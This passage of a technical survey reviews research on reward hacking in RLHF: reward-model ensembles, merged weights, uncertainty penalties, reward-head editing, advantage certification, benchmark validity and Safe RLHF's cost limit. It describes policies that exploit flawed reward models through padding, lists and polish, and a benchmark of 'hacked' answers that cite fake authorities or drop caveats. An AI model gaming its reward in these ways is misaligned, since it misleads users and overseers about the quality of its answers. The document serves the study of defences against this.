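This approaches the mean as τ grows and the lowest score as τ approaches zero. For fairly large τ, it is close to the mean minus the variance divided by 2τ. At τ = 1, the exploitative answer gets 2.01 and the sound one 2.96.

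### Results for best-of-n and PPO

Coste and colleagues used an open policy model with 1.4 billion parameters and an open gold reward model with 7 billion. The policy generated two answers to each of about 46,000 instructions, and the gold model picked the better one. In a second version of the dataset, they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among human annotators.

Most ensembles had five members with 44 million parameters each. All five used the same training data and settings and differed only in the random seed, which set the starting values of the output layer and the order of the data.

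For best-of-n, Coste and colleagues sampled up to 12,500 answers per prompt. The ensembles' final gold scores were higher than those of single reward models, by about 30% when labels were clean and by up to about 75% when they were noisy. Worst-case scoring and the variance penalty showed no overoptimisation, but averaging the ensemble's scores led to overoptimisation when labels were noisy.

Win rates are easier to interpret than percentage gains in a reward score, which depend on where the scale puts zero, and the win rates here were more modest. With noisy labels, the gold model scored the ensemble's answer higher than a single model's in 57.8% of cases for the mean, 58.3% for worst-case scoring and 58.2% for the variance penalty. The choice of rule hardly mattered, so most of the benefit in best-of-n came from having five models. With larger members of 1.3 billion parameters, the win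 rate was 72.3% for the mean and 73.8% for the variance penalty.

The rule for combining the reward models' scores mattered more under PPO. With noisy labels and 1.3-billion-parameter reward models, policies trained with the variance penalty won 63.1% of comparisons against policies trained with a single reward model, and those trained with the mean won 56.2%. With 7-million-parameter reward models, the mean was no better than a single model (50.8%), while the variance penalty reached 59.0%.

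Without a KL penalty, the two cautious rules reduced overoptimisation under PPO but did not eliminate it. A small KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.01, prevented the remaining overoptimisation without noticeably lowering the gold score. The score stayed near its best even when Coste and colleagues extended training from 3,000 to 10,000 steps. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2 to prevent overoptimisation, and a penalty that strong held back learning considerably.

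With noisy labels and the mean rule, the variance between the ensemble members' scores grew about 2.5 times during PPO, so the policy was moving towards answers on which the members disagreed. With a variance penalty of λ = 0.1, the variance grew by only about 20%.

Ensembles of four reward models did noticeably better than ensembles of three, and adding a fifth helped little. Developers can't get the same benefit by using validation loss to pick a single model, because the member with the highest loss showed no overoptimisation in best-of-n, while some with lower losses did.

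The design favours ensembles in that it flips labels at random, which doesn't push all five members towards the same mistake. Human annotators who tend to prefer long answers could mislead all five in the same way.

### When the members share an error

Eisenstein and colleagues tested ensembles on human preference data. They pretrained T5, a Google language model, from scratch five times at each of three sizes, up to 3 billion parameters, and fine-tuned every copy five times for each task. This let them compare two kinds of five-member ensemble. In one, the members came from different pretraining runs. In the other, they shared a pretraining run and differed only in the fine-tuning seed, as in Coste and colleagues' experiments.

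The 25 reward models for a given task and size were about equally accurate on ordinary validation data, but they often scored different answers highest. Given 64 summaries of a Reddit post, two of the largest reward models gave the same summary the top score 43% of the time if they shared a pretraining run and 26% if they did not. Ensembles also performed better when their members came from different pretraining runs. The table shows how often the chosen answer beat an ordinary answer from the starting policy, using 3-billion-parameter reward models and the mean rule.

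| Reward model | Summaries, best of 64 | Helpful dialogue, best of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Single | 85.3% | 77.9% |
| Five, differing in fine-tuning | 87.3% | 80.5% |
| Five, differing in pretraining | 90.0% | 81.6% |

The judge in this table was a larger T5 reward model trained on the same preferences, so it may share some of the ensemble members' errors. A second judge, Google's PaLM 2, was not trained on those preferences. In its ratings, ensembles whose members had different pretraining again did better on summaries, but the two kinds of ensemble did not differ significantly on dialogue. Its ratings also showed more reward hacking under PPO than the T5 judge's did.

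Ensembling did not make up for using small reward models. With 220-million-parameter reward models and the weakest KL penalty, PPO summaries received an average T5 reward of −1.78 with a single model, −1.31 with an ensemble whose members differed in fine-tuning, and −0.82 with one whose members differed in pretraining. With a KL penalty ten times as strong, a single model reached −0.40, better than either ensemble under the weakest penalty.

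Cautious rules for combining scores also helped less than they had for Coste and colleagues. The mean was usually the best rule or close to it, and Eisenstein and colleagues found worst-case scoring inferior overall. The cautious rules did slightly better only on summarization with the smaller members. Coste and colleagues mostly used even smaller members, which may be why cautious rules worked so well for them.

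The more serious limit was that ensembles did not stop PPO from changing the policies' answers in unwanted ways. About 8% of the answers in the dialogue data contained lists, but after PPO with an ensemble, about half of the policy's answers did. Summaries doubled in length, but when the reward was for factual accuracy, they became shorter and left out numbers. Training on the individual members produced similar changes, so the members had errors in common.

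No rule for combining scores can correct an error that all the members share. Suppose three reward models score an answer with a needless list at 5.0, 4.9 and 5.1. The mean is 5.0, the lowest score is 4.9 and the variance is under 0.01. This answer scores higher than the sound answer in the earlier table under every rule, and raising λ doesn't help because its scores vary less than the sound answer's.

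Each member's error has a shared part and an independent part with variance σ². Averaging $k$ members cuts the variance of the independent part to σ²/$k$, a reduction of 80% for five members, but leaves the shared part unchanged. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves a matching result for policies. As the ensemble grows, the trained policy converges to the best policy for the members' average reward, which is the wrong policy if that average is biased.

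Eisenstein and colleagues say the warning was missing because disagreement within an ensemble is a good sign of uncertainty near the boundary between good and bad answers, but understates it far from the training data, where PPO can take the policy. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) recounts earlier evidence of this problem, a 2022 study in which Adam Gleave and Geoffrey Irving found that an ensemble's uncertainty was only weakly related to its actual errors. They attributed this partly to the members' shared pretrained model.

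### Cheaper substitutes

PPO uses four models, and replacing its single reward model with an ensemble of five raises the total to eight. At two bytes per parameter, five 7-billion-parameter reward models take up 70 gigabytes, compared with 14 for one, and each has to score every answer. Varying the pretraining takes far more compute, because it means pretraining a language model five times.

In *WARM*, Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024) merge the members of the ensemble into one reward model, so only one model has to run during reinforcement learning. They fine-tune several reward models from one pretrained model, varying the data order, the learning rate and the starting checkpoint, and then average the weights. Shared pretraining keeps the networks similar enough that the merged model is at least as accurate as its members are on average, whereas averaging the weights of unrelated networks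 would normally ruin them.

In a simplified mathematical model, averaging weights also suppresses features that few fine-tuning runs learn. If a run learns a feature with probability $p$, the feature's contribution is scaled by $p$ when scores are averaged but by $p^2$ when weights are averaged. With weight averaging, a feature that 90% of runs learn is therefore scaled by 0.81, and one that 10% learn by 0.01. Consistent with this, when Ramé and colleagues flipped a quarter of the labels, the merged model memorised fewer of the flipped labels than an average of scores did.

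In a summarisation experiment that used a simpler relative of PPO, a policy trained on a merger of six reward models won 79.4% of comparisons with one trained on the best single model, as judged by a language model. The ensemble in the comparison had only two members, so the experiment does not show that merging beats an ensemble of five.

Merging also can't remove a shared error, because a feature that every run learns keeps its full weight. Ramé and colleagues expect a merged model to reward length if all its members do. A merged model provides no measure of disagreement among its members. Merging also can't combine reward models from different pretraining runs, and Eisenstein and colleagues got their best ensembles from such models.

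Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, get an uncertainty estimate from a single reward model. The model's last layer represents each answer as a vector $e$ of $d$ numbers, and the score is a weighted sum of them. The uncertainty is

$$U=b\sqrt{e^{\top}M^{-1}e},\qquad M=cI+\sum_i e_ie_i^{\top}$$

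where the sum runs over the answers in the preference data, $b$ is a coefficient to tune and $cI$ is a small term that makes $M$ invertible. In two dimensions, suppose $M$ has 100 and 4 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. A vector of length 1 in the first direction, which is common in the training data, has an uncertainty of 0.1$b$. In the rarer second direction, the uncertainty is 0.5$b$.

This formula measures how unfamiliar an answer is, so it could flag some answers that every member of an ensemble would overrate, though it would miss those that look familiar. The theory behind it assumes an infinitely wide network, so the experiments matter more. In a gold-model test with a 7-billion-parameter reward model, $U$ rose as the proxy's score diverged from the gold score. On summaries, disagreement among three 3-billion-parameter models, which are about as large in total, was a poorer signal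 of this divergence, and using five models did not solve the problem.

Zhang and colleagues then trained policies on human preferences and had GPT-4 compare the answers, with people deciding the unclear cases. On summaries, subtracting $U$ from each answer's reward beat standard PPO by 50% to 30%, with the rest tied. Their full method looks for the reward model, within a margin of error, that is least favourable to the policy's answers as a whole, and also compares those answers with good reference answers. It beat standard PPO by 75% to 18%, but beat a version of PPO that also used the reference answers by only 55% to 39%. Much of the gain therefore came from the reference answers.

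Bayesian methods produce a distribution over rewards. *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2024) trains one reward model with LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. It then fits a normal distribution over the added weights, which gives every answer an expected reward and a variance to penalise.

*Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (Yan, Lou and colleagues, 2024) builds a Bayesian ensemble from several small output heads on one shared model. Each head outputs a mean and a standard deviation for the reward, and the most confident head supplies the main reward. The training objective mixes this reward with a worst-case reward, because Yan and colleagues expect worst-case scoring alone to give mediocre results everywhere. Sharing one model saves a lot of memory, but errors in how that model represents an answer affect every head.

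The table compares the costs, taking five members for each ensemble and for the merger.

| Method | Training | Memory during RL | Work per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full ensemble, shared pretraining | 5 fine-tunings | 5 models | 5 passes |
| Full ensemble, different pretraining | 5 pretrainings and fine-tunings | 5 models | 5 passes |
| LoRA ensemble | 5 sets of added matrices | 1 model and 5 sets of matrices | 5 passes |
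| Heads on a shared model (Yan and colleagues) | 1 model, in two stages | 1 model and 5 small heads | 1 pass |
| Merged weights (Ramé and colleagues) | 5 fine-tunings | 1 model | 1 pass |
| Last-layer uncertainty (Zhang and colleagues) | 1 fine-tuning | 1 model and a $d \times d$ matrix | 1 pass and about $d^2$ operations |
| Bayesian LoRA | 1 fine-tuning and a fit afterwards | 1 model and the fitted distribution | 1 pass and a variance calculation |

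*Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble* (2024) cites work in which separate heads on a shared model did about as well as a full ensemble. If that result holds, using five full copies of the model adds little over using one copy with several heads.

### Ensembles since 2025

The experiments from 2023 and 2024 used small models. The largest ensemble members had 1.3 billion parameters for Coste and colleagues and 3 billion for Eisenstein and colleagues. Zhang and colleagues also measured disagreement among three 7-billion-parameter models, but left tests at around 70 billion to future work. We can't tell from these results whether a full ensemble of much larger reward models would be worth the extra computation. Larger members are already harder to exploit, but they could still all learn the same bias from the same labels.

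Research in 2025 and 2026 still penalises uncertainty but explores other ways to measure it. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) estimates it with either an ensemble or a prompted language model. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) trains a single model to infer a distribution over rewards from a few demonstrations.

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) argues that ensembles require too much computation for large models that are scored during training. It replaces them with a single reward model that predicts several quantiles of the reward. The median is the score, and the width of the predicted range is the measure of uncertainty.

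That paper is about GRPO, where a single wrong score can be especially damaging. If three answers in a group of four score 1 and a reward model wrongly gives the fourth a 5, the group's mean rises to 2. GRPO then reinforces the overrated answer and makes the other three less likely, even if all four are equally good.

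## Making a single reward model harder to exploit

An ensemble can catch an error only if some of its members don't make it, and every extra member adds to the compute needed for scoring. Other researchers use a single reward model and change how it is trained, edit it after training, or make the policy learn less from the least reliable scores.

### Overconfident scores on unfamiliar answers

A reward model's score is $w \cdot h$, where $h$ is the last-layer vector for the answer, known as its hidden state, and the weights $w$ are the reward head. Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, trace exploitable scores to the lengths, or norms, of the hidden states. The margin between the preferred answer and the rejected one is

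$$w\cdot(h_w-h_l)=\lVert w\rVert\,\lVert h_w-h_l\rVert\cos\psi$$

where $\psi$ is the angle between $w$ and the difference of the two hidden states. In their reward models, the norm of $w$ stayed close to its starting value of 1. That leaves two ways to lower the Bradley–Terry loss. Training can turn the difference towards $w$, which means learning what people prefer, or it can simply make the difference longer.

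Suppose the cosine is 0.5 and the difference has length 2. The margin is then 1, and the predicted preference is 73%. At length 10, the margin is 5 and the predicted preference is 99.3%, although the model has learned nothing new about which answer is better. Training on pairs that the model already ranks correctly therefore keeps lengthening the hidden states, some much more than others. The norms fall in a different range on unfamiliar answers, so an answer can get an extreme score just because its hidden state is long.

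Hong and colleagues add a penalty to the loss for each batch of $B$ pairs:

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{BT}}+\lambda\Big(\frac{1}{2B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\big[r(x_i,y_{w,i})+r(x_i,y_{l,i})\big]\Big)^2$$

The term in brackets is the average score in the batch, which the penalty pulls towards zero. Eisenstein and colleagues applied a similar penalty to each pair to keep the scores of an ensemble's members comparable.

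As the formula is written, the penalty's gradient depends only on the batch average, so it pushes every score equally, and scores of +50 and −50 cancel out and add nothing to the penalty. This contradicts Hong and colleagues' argument that the penalty pushes hardest on the most extreme scores. The hidden-state norms did become much less spread out in their experiments, so the penalty has the intended effect, but their derivation doesn't fully explain why.

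They trained reward models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on answers from 17 language models, with labels from a gold reward model. When an ordinary reward model was tested on new prompts, its rank correlation with the gold model was 0.705 for answers from the same 17 models and 0.587 for answers from four other models. The penalty gave the best agreement with the gold model in every test. A loss that stretches the margin even further did worse than the ordinary one, as the explanation predicts. Removing the norms' influence altogether also did worse, so the norms seem to carry some useful information.

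They then trained 8-billion-parameter reward models on a public preference dataset and tested them on RM-Bench, a benchmark of answer pairs. In its hard pairs, the wrong answer is longer and better formatted than the right one.

| Strength of the penalty (λ) | Hard pairs | Normal pairs | Easy pairs | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.8% | 74.0% | 88.4% | 70.1% |
| 0.001 | 52.1% | 73.5% | 85.0% | 70.2% |
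| 0.01 | 55.7% | 72.5% | 81.9% | 70.0% |

Overall accuracy did not change. The gains on hard pairs came with losses on easy ones, probably because the ordinary model had been getting some easy pairs right on style alone. The change may still be worthwhile, since Hong and colleagues cite a finding that accuracy on hard pairs predicts the quality of the trained policy, while accuracy on easy pairs hardly does.

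They trained the policies with RLOO, a relative of GRPO that compares each answer's reward with the average of the others in its group. In a gold-model test, the gold score stopped rising halfway through training with the ordinary reward model but kept rising with the penalised one. They then tested a 1.5-billion-parameter policy trained with the 8-billion-parameter reward models (λ = 0.001) on AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 compares answers with those of a reference model. The length-adjusted win rate was 8.41% with the ordinary reward model and 9.02% with the penalised one. The policy trained with the penalised model gave answers that were 39% shorter on average. The 0.6-point difference in win rate is small, so the main benefit was about the same quality without the padding.

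### Separating length from quality

Length and formatting are the best-known spurious features, meaning features that go along with quality in the training data without causing it. Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, try to keep such features out of the score by changing how the reward model computes it:

$$r(x,y)=\sum_k \theta_k\,\Phi_k,\qquad \theta_k\ge 0,\ \Phi_k\ge 0$$

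Here $\theta_k$ is how strongly factor $k$ is present in this answer, and $\Phi_k$ is the factor's weight, which is the same for every answer. The model learns a probability distribution over both, starting from priors that favour values near zero, so a factor keeps a large weight only if it helps to predict the labels. Suppose a factor that responds to length has strength 1.5 in a long answer. If its weight is 0.8, it adds 1.2 to the score, but if training has shrunk the weight to zero, it adds nothing however long the answer is.

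On the hard pairs of RM-Bench, the new reward model favoured long answers much less than an ordinary 2-billion-parameter reward model did, but it still picked the better answer less often than guessing would. The correlation between an answer's length and its score fell from 0.488 to 0.123, while accuracy rose only from 33.6% to about 36%.

The method also doesn't identify which factors are spurious. If annotators consistently prefer longer answers, length helps predict their choices, so the length factor will probably keep its weight. The method is better suited to inconsistent errors, and it held up well when Duan and colleagues flipped up to 40% of the labels at random.

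They also used a larger version in PPO to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama chat model. GPT-4.1 preferred the trained model's answers in 50% of cases and the original's in 22%, with the rest tied. Two human experts compared 50 pairs and favoured the trained model by 51% to 31% on average. But both comparisons were with Llama before PPO, and PPO with an ordinary reward model might also have improved it.

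### Editing the reward head

Both of these methods require training a reward model, whereas *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) edits the head of one that is already trained. The paper also introduces RewardHackBench, a set of 1,203 pairs, each matching a sound answer with a "hacked" one that has a specific flaw. The flaws follow 13 patterns, such as citing fake authorities, leaving out a required step of reasoning, removing necessary caveats or answering a slightly different question.

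About two thirds of the pairs concern law, policy and compliance. For these pairs, two New York attorneys prepared the questions and sound answers, and GPT-5-mini rewrote the answers to add a flaw while keeping them roughly the same length. The other 419 pairs come from an existing benchmark.

Liu and colleagues tested eight open reward models with 0.6 to 20 billion parameters. On average, they scored the sound answer higher in 68% to 84% of pairs, but some did far worse on particular patterns. One 3-billion-parameter model chose the sound answer in only 21% of the pairs where the flaw was a missing caveat. Larger models were not always more robust, as the 20-billion-parameter model scored lower overall than 3- and 8-billion-parameter models from another family.

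For each reward model, Liu and colleagues picked the three or four professional patterns that it handled worst. They took the training pairs on which the model was fooled, subtracted the sound answer's hidden state from the hacked one's, and averaged the differences for each pattern. These averages span a "hacking" subspace. If $P$ is the projection onto that subspace, the new head is

$$w_{\text{new}}=w-\alpha Pw$$

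An invented example in two dimensions shows the effect. Let the first coordinate of the hidden state stand for substance and the second for polish, and let $w=(1,1)$. A sound answer at $(2,1)$ scores 3 and a hacked answer at $(1,4)$ scores 5. The difference between them is $(-1,3)$, and the part of $w$ that lies along this direction is

$$Pw=\frac{(1,1)\cdot(-1,3)}{(-1)^2+3^2}\,(-1,3)=(-0.2,\ 0.6)$$

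With α = 1, the new head is $(1.2, 0.4)$, and both answers score 2.8 because the head gives no weight to the direction in which they differ. With α = 1.25, the head is $(1.25, 0.25)$, and the sound answer scores 2.75 while the other scores 2.25. Liu and colleagues chose α separately for each reward model using held-out pairs. All eight values were between 1.1 and 2.5, so the edited heads penalize the hacking directions.

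The edit also shrinks the reward for genuine differences in polish. An answer at $(2,3)$ is as substantial as the sound one and better presented, but its lead falls from 2 points under the old head to 0.5 under the new one.

The edit raised pairwise accuracy on the targeted patterns by more than 20 percentage points on average, compared with about 7 for fine-tuning on the same examples mixed with general preference data. On the other patterns, three of the eight models got slightly worse, by at most 1.9 points. Seven of the eight improved on the hard pairs of RM-Bench, so the edit also helps outside the benchmark used to find the directions.

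The hacking directions overlap with a general direction for elaborate style, but removing only the style direction did not help on the targeted patterns. Liu and colleagues did not train a policy against any edited reward model. An edit removes only the directions someone has found, and a policy trained with reinforcement learning may well learn to exploit others.

### Learning less from fragile scores

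A developer can also leave the reward model alone and intervene when the algorithm calculates the advantage. If an advantage has the wrong sign, the policy learns the opposite of what it should. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, ask how much the reward head would have to change before an answer's advantage $A_j$ changed sign. They work with Dr. GRPO, the variant of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. For a group of answers with average hidden state $\bar h$, the smallest such change is

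$$\Delta_j=\frac{|A_j|}{\lVert h_j-\bar h\rVert}$$

SignCert-PO assumes that the reward model's head could be wrong by up to ε in any direction and replaces each advantage with its worst case, $(1-\varepsilon/\Delta_j)A_j$.

For example, suppose ε is 0.1 and two answers each have an advantage of +0.4. If the first answer's hidden state is 2 units from the group's average, an error in the head can lower its advantage by at most 0.2, so the policy learns from +0.2. If the second answer's hidden state is 8 units away, an error can lower its advantage by up to 0.8, so the policy learns from −0.4 and becomes less likely to give that answer. SignCert-PO chooses ε so that the advantage changes sign for a fixed fraction of the answers in each batch.

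The uncertainty estimate of Zhang, Ton and colleagues from the previous section also uses the last layer, but it requires the reward model's training data. SignCert-PO works without that data, so it can be used with a downloaded reward model, and it adds almost nothing to the training time.

Ono and colleagues tested it in the gold-model design. The table shows how often a gold judge preferred the policy's answers to reference answers, before and after reinforcement learning.

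| Task and policy | Before RL | Dr. GRPO | SignCert-PO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7% | 21.0% | 60.0% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3% | 66.9% | 66.0% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2% | 63.6% | 72.0% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6% | 89.9% | 91.2% |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8% | 26.9% | 48.6% |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9% | 42.3% | 50.8% |

On the instruction-following task, ordinary training made both policies worse, while SignCert-PO improved them. The gains were largest when the reward model was weak or had little training data. SignCert-PO produced no gain with the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on summaries, and a rival method that regularises the reward model reached 78.3%.

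Ono and colleagues used the gold judge's verdicts to tune every method, which is much harder when the judges are people. SignCert-PO also still needs a KL penalty. When the penalty was very weak, the gold score collapsed as it did under Dr. GRPO. SignCert-PO also can't detect the reward model's confident errors, because it treats a large advantage as reliable when the answer's hidden state is ordinary.

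### A policy that outruns its reward model

Ono and colleagues also tracked how often the reward model ranked the policy's own answers correctly. Under Dr. GRPO with the small Pythia model, the reward model's accuracy fell towards 50%, little better than guessing, as the policy moved away from its starting point. SignCert-PO held the accuracy at around 60%.

Such a decline is expected when the reward model stays fixed, because it was trained on comparisons of the supervised model's answers and the policy soon writes different ones. Training the policy also favours answers that the reward model overrates, so the reward model's errors become more common among the policy's answers than in a random sample.

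New human comparisons of the current policy's answers would help, but they are expensive. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) instead retrains the reward model on the old comparisons with new weights. A comparison counts for more if the current policy is more likely than the supervised model to write the answers in it. In the standard form of this weighting, if the policy is three times as likely as the supervised model to write one answer of a pair and half as likely to write the other, the pair gets a weight of 3 × 0.5 = 1.5. Training then prioritizes accuracy on the kind of answer the policy writes now.

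In theory, the retraining should follow every policy update, but Ackermann and colleagues found that retraining once every several updates was enough to clearly beat other methods on summaries and chatbot answers. The method requires the probability the supervised model gave each answer in the data, which is unavailable if the comparisons came from unknown models. The weights can also become extreme. If both answers in a pair have a log ratio of 5, the pair gets a weight of about 22,000. Weighting also can't provide information about answers that nobody compared.

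*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) introduces R2M, a method that updates the reward model at every training step without human labels. R2M feeds the policy's hidden states into the reward model through a small added module. After each policy update, it trains only this module and the reward head, treating the highest-scored answer in each group as preferred to the lowest-scored one.

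With an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy and RLOO, R2M raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 28.4% to 34.5%. On summaries, a smaller policy's win rate rose from 75.3% to 81.6%. The reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons also rose, from 72.3% to 78.6% in the Llama run.

A reward model can improve by training on its own preference labels, which is surprising because a model that overrates long answers will also label them as preferred. Experiments by Huang and colleagues show that this risk is real. When they updated the reward head in the same way but without the policy's hidden states, the win rate on summaries fell to 66.9%, well below the result with a fixed reward model. The hidden states evidently add useful information, but the method still has no outside check on its labels.

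### Whether benchmark accuracy predicts training results

Developers usually choose a reward model by its accuracy on a benchmark, meaning the share of answers it ranks correctly. The best-known benchmark is RewardBench, but *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) found that among the top reward models, those with higher RewardBench scores tended to produce worse policies.

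*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor to RewardBench with 1,865 prompts, most of them unpublished questions from real chatbot users. For most prompts, the reward model has to pick the one right answer out of four, so guessing scores 25%. Another part uses questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow, where a good reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one without strongly favouring red over green. Leading models on RewardBench scored at least 20 points lower on RewardBench 2.

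Scores on the new benchmark correlated strongly with best-of-n results, but Malik and colleagues call the benchmark only a helpful signal for PPO. PPO could produce a much worse policy when the reward model came from a different model lineage than the policy, even if that reward model scored higher on the benchmark. Best-of-n uses only the ranking of answers from a fixed policy, which is close to what the benchmark measures. PPO also depends on the size of the differences between scores, and it changes the answers that the reward model has to judge.

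Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove that the size of the differences between scores can matter more than accuracy. They define reward variance as the variance of the scores over the answers the policy is likely to write. When it is low, all the advantages are small, so the policy barely changes. The time needed for a given improvement in true quality is at least proportional to the inverse cube root of the variance.

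Suppose a policy writes three answers to a prompt equally often, and two reward models score them as follows.

| | True quality | Reward model A | Reward model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer 1 | 0.9 | 0.51 | 0.9 |
| Answer 2 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.1 |
| Answer 3 | 0.1 | 0.49 | 0.5 |
| Pairs ranked correctly | | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Reward variance | | 0.00007 | 0.107 |

Model A ranks every pair correctly, but its reward variance is 1,600 times smaller than Model B's, so its minimum training time is about 12 times as long. Model B misranks the two worse answers, but training with it quickly moves the policy towards the best one. Razin and colleagues prove that, in extreme cases, training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with one that ranks almost every pair wrongly.

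The theorems assume exact gradients, and the comparison between reward models also assumes a simplified policy with a separate parameter for each answer. Razin and colleagues found the same pattern in experiments with language models of up to 8 billion parameters. In some cases, training on a proxy with high variance produced a better policy than training on the true reward.

Multiplying all of a reward model's scores by ten would raise its variance without making it more useful for training, so Razin and colleagues normalise the scores before they compare models. The variance that matters is in the scores a reward model gives to a particular policy's answers. The same reward model can separate one policy's answers clearly and give another's nearly equal scores, which may partly explain why lineage mattered in RewardBench 2. Developers choosing a reward model would therefore learn more from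 checking its ranking and spread of scores on samples from their own policy than from its place on a public leaderboard.

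## Safe RLHF: helpfulness under a limit on harm

Even a reward model that nobody could exploit would hide conflicts between goals if it gave each answer a single score. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a user who asks how to become a serial killer. One answer is complete and well organised, while the other refuses and mentions the legal risks. An annotator picking the better answer must first decide whether helpfulness or harmlessness matters more.

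Safe RLHF keeps helpfulness and harmlessness separate until the policy update. It changes the preference data, how the reward model is trained and how rewards are combined.

### Two questions and two models

Annotators first checked each answer against 14 categories of harm, such as hate speech, financial crime and self-harm, and labelled it safe if it posed no risk in any of them and harmful otherwise. They then ranked the answers to each prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness.

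Asking annotators about helpfulness and safety separately made the labels more consistent. Annotators agreed 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, but only 61.7% when they gave one overall preference. Training with PPO on the overall preferences made the policy more helpful but improved its harmlessness far less than Safe RLHF did.

The helpfulness rankings train an ordinary reward model. The harmlessness rankings train a cost model, which gives higher scores to more harmful answers. Developers who want to limit the cost need a scale on which zero means something, which comparisons alone don't provide. Dai and colleagues therefore add the safety labels to the loss for each pair:

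$$\mathcal L_C=-\log\sigma(C_w-C_l)-\log\sigma(s_wC_w)-\log\sigma(s_lC_l)$$

Here $C_w$ is the cost of the more harmful answer, $C_l$ is the cost of the other, and $s$ is +1 for an answer labelled harmful and −1 for one labelled safe. A harmful answer with a cost of 2 adds 0.13 to the loss through its label, and one with a cost of −1 adds 1.31. Training therefore pushes the costs of harmful answers above zero and those of safe answers below it. The cost model gave 95.6% of test answers a cost with the correct sign in the first round of training and about 85% in the next two.

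The rankings matter as well as the labels. When Dai and colleagues used the output of a plain safety classifier as the cost, harmlessness improved much less.

### A penalty that adjusts itself

Ideally, every answer the policy might give would have a cost of zero or less. Reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that, so Dai and colleagues limit the average cost instead. With a general limit $L$, which *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) also uses in its account of the method, the objective is

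$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb E[R(x,y)]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb E[C(x,y)]\le L$$

The standard way to solve such a problem is to turn the limit into a penalty with an adjustable weight λ, called a Lagrange multiplier. The policy learns to maximise $R-\lambda C$, and after each update the multiplier changes according to

$$\ln\lambda_{k+1}=\ln\lambda_k+\alpha\,\lambda_k\,(\bar C-L)$$

where $\bar C$ is a moving average of the cost and α is a step size. Suppose λ is 1, α is 0.04 and the limit is −3. If the average cost is −1, it exceeds the limit by 2, and λ rises to 1.08. If the average cost is −4, λ falls to 0.96. The logarithm keeps λ positive.

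Two answers to the same prompt show what the multiplier does. Answer A has a reward of 4 and a cost of 2, and answer B has a reward of 2 and a cost of −1.

| Multiplier λ | Score of A (4 − 2λ) | Score of B (2 + λ) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.5 | 3.00 | 2.50 |
| 2/3 | 2.67 | 2.67 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 3.00 |

Training favours answer A while the multiplier λ is below two thirds. This raises the average cost, and once that cost is over the limit, λ rises too. When λ passes two thirds, training favours B instead and the average cost falls.

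PPO calculates one advantage from the reward and another from the cost. The policy loss weights them by $1/(1+\lambda)$ and $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$, so a large multiplier $\lambda$ puts more weight on the cost without making the whole update larger. Dai and colleagues also split the KL penalty equally between reward and cost. Because the two weights sum to one, the total penalty for moving away from the reference policy doesn't change with $\lambda$.

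### Three rounds of training

Dai and colleagues started from Alpaca-7B, a small open model trained to follow instructions, and ran three rounds of training. In each round they collected answers from the latest model, had them labelled, trained new reward and cost models and ran PPO. Before the second and third rounds, researchers also attacked the current model with prompts designed to produce harmful answers, and added the kinds that succeeded to the training prompts.

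| | Beaver-v1 | Beaver-v2 | Beaver-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | Alpaca-7B | Beaver-v1 | Beaver-v2 |
| Limit on average cost | 0 | −3 | −3 |
| Multiplier at the start | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Step size for the multiplier | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

Annotators judged 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's answers to the evaluation prompts harmful, compared with 2.45% of Beaver-v3's. Many of these prompts were written to provoke harmful answers. In human comparisons, Beaver-v3's Elo rating was 364 points higher than Alpaca-7B's for helpfulness and 238 points higher for harmlessness, which correspond to winning about 89% and 80% of comparisons between the two. With GPT-4 as the judge, the gains were 245 points for helpfulness and 268 for harmlessness.

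These are large improvements over a weak starting point. They combine the effects of new labels, new prompts and further training under the limit, all of which came with each round. A comparison with fixed weights is more informative about the multiplier itself.

### Fixed weights and the Pareto front

The simplest alternative is to train on $R-\nu C$ with a fixed weight ν. Dai and colleagues tried seven weights between 0.01 and 100 and used GPT-4 to evaluate the results. Weights of 0.5 or less sacrificed harmlessness, and weights of 5 or more sacrificed helpfulness. Weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance but improved the model less than Safe RLHF did.

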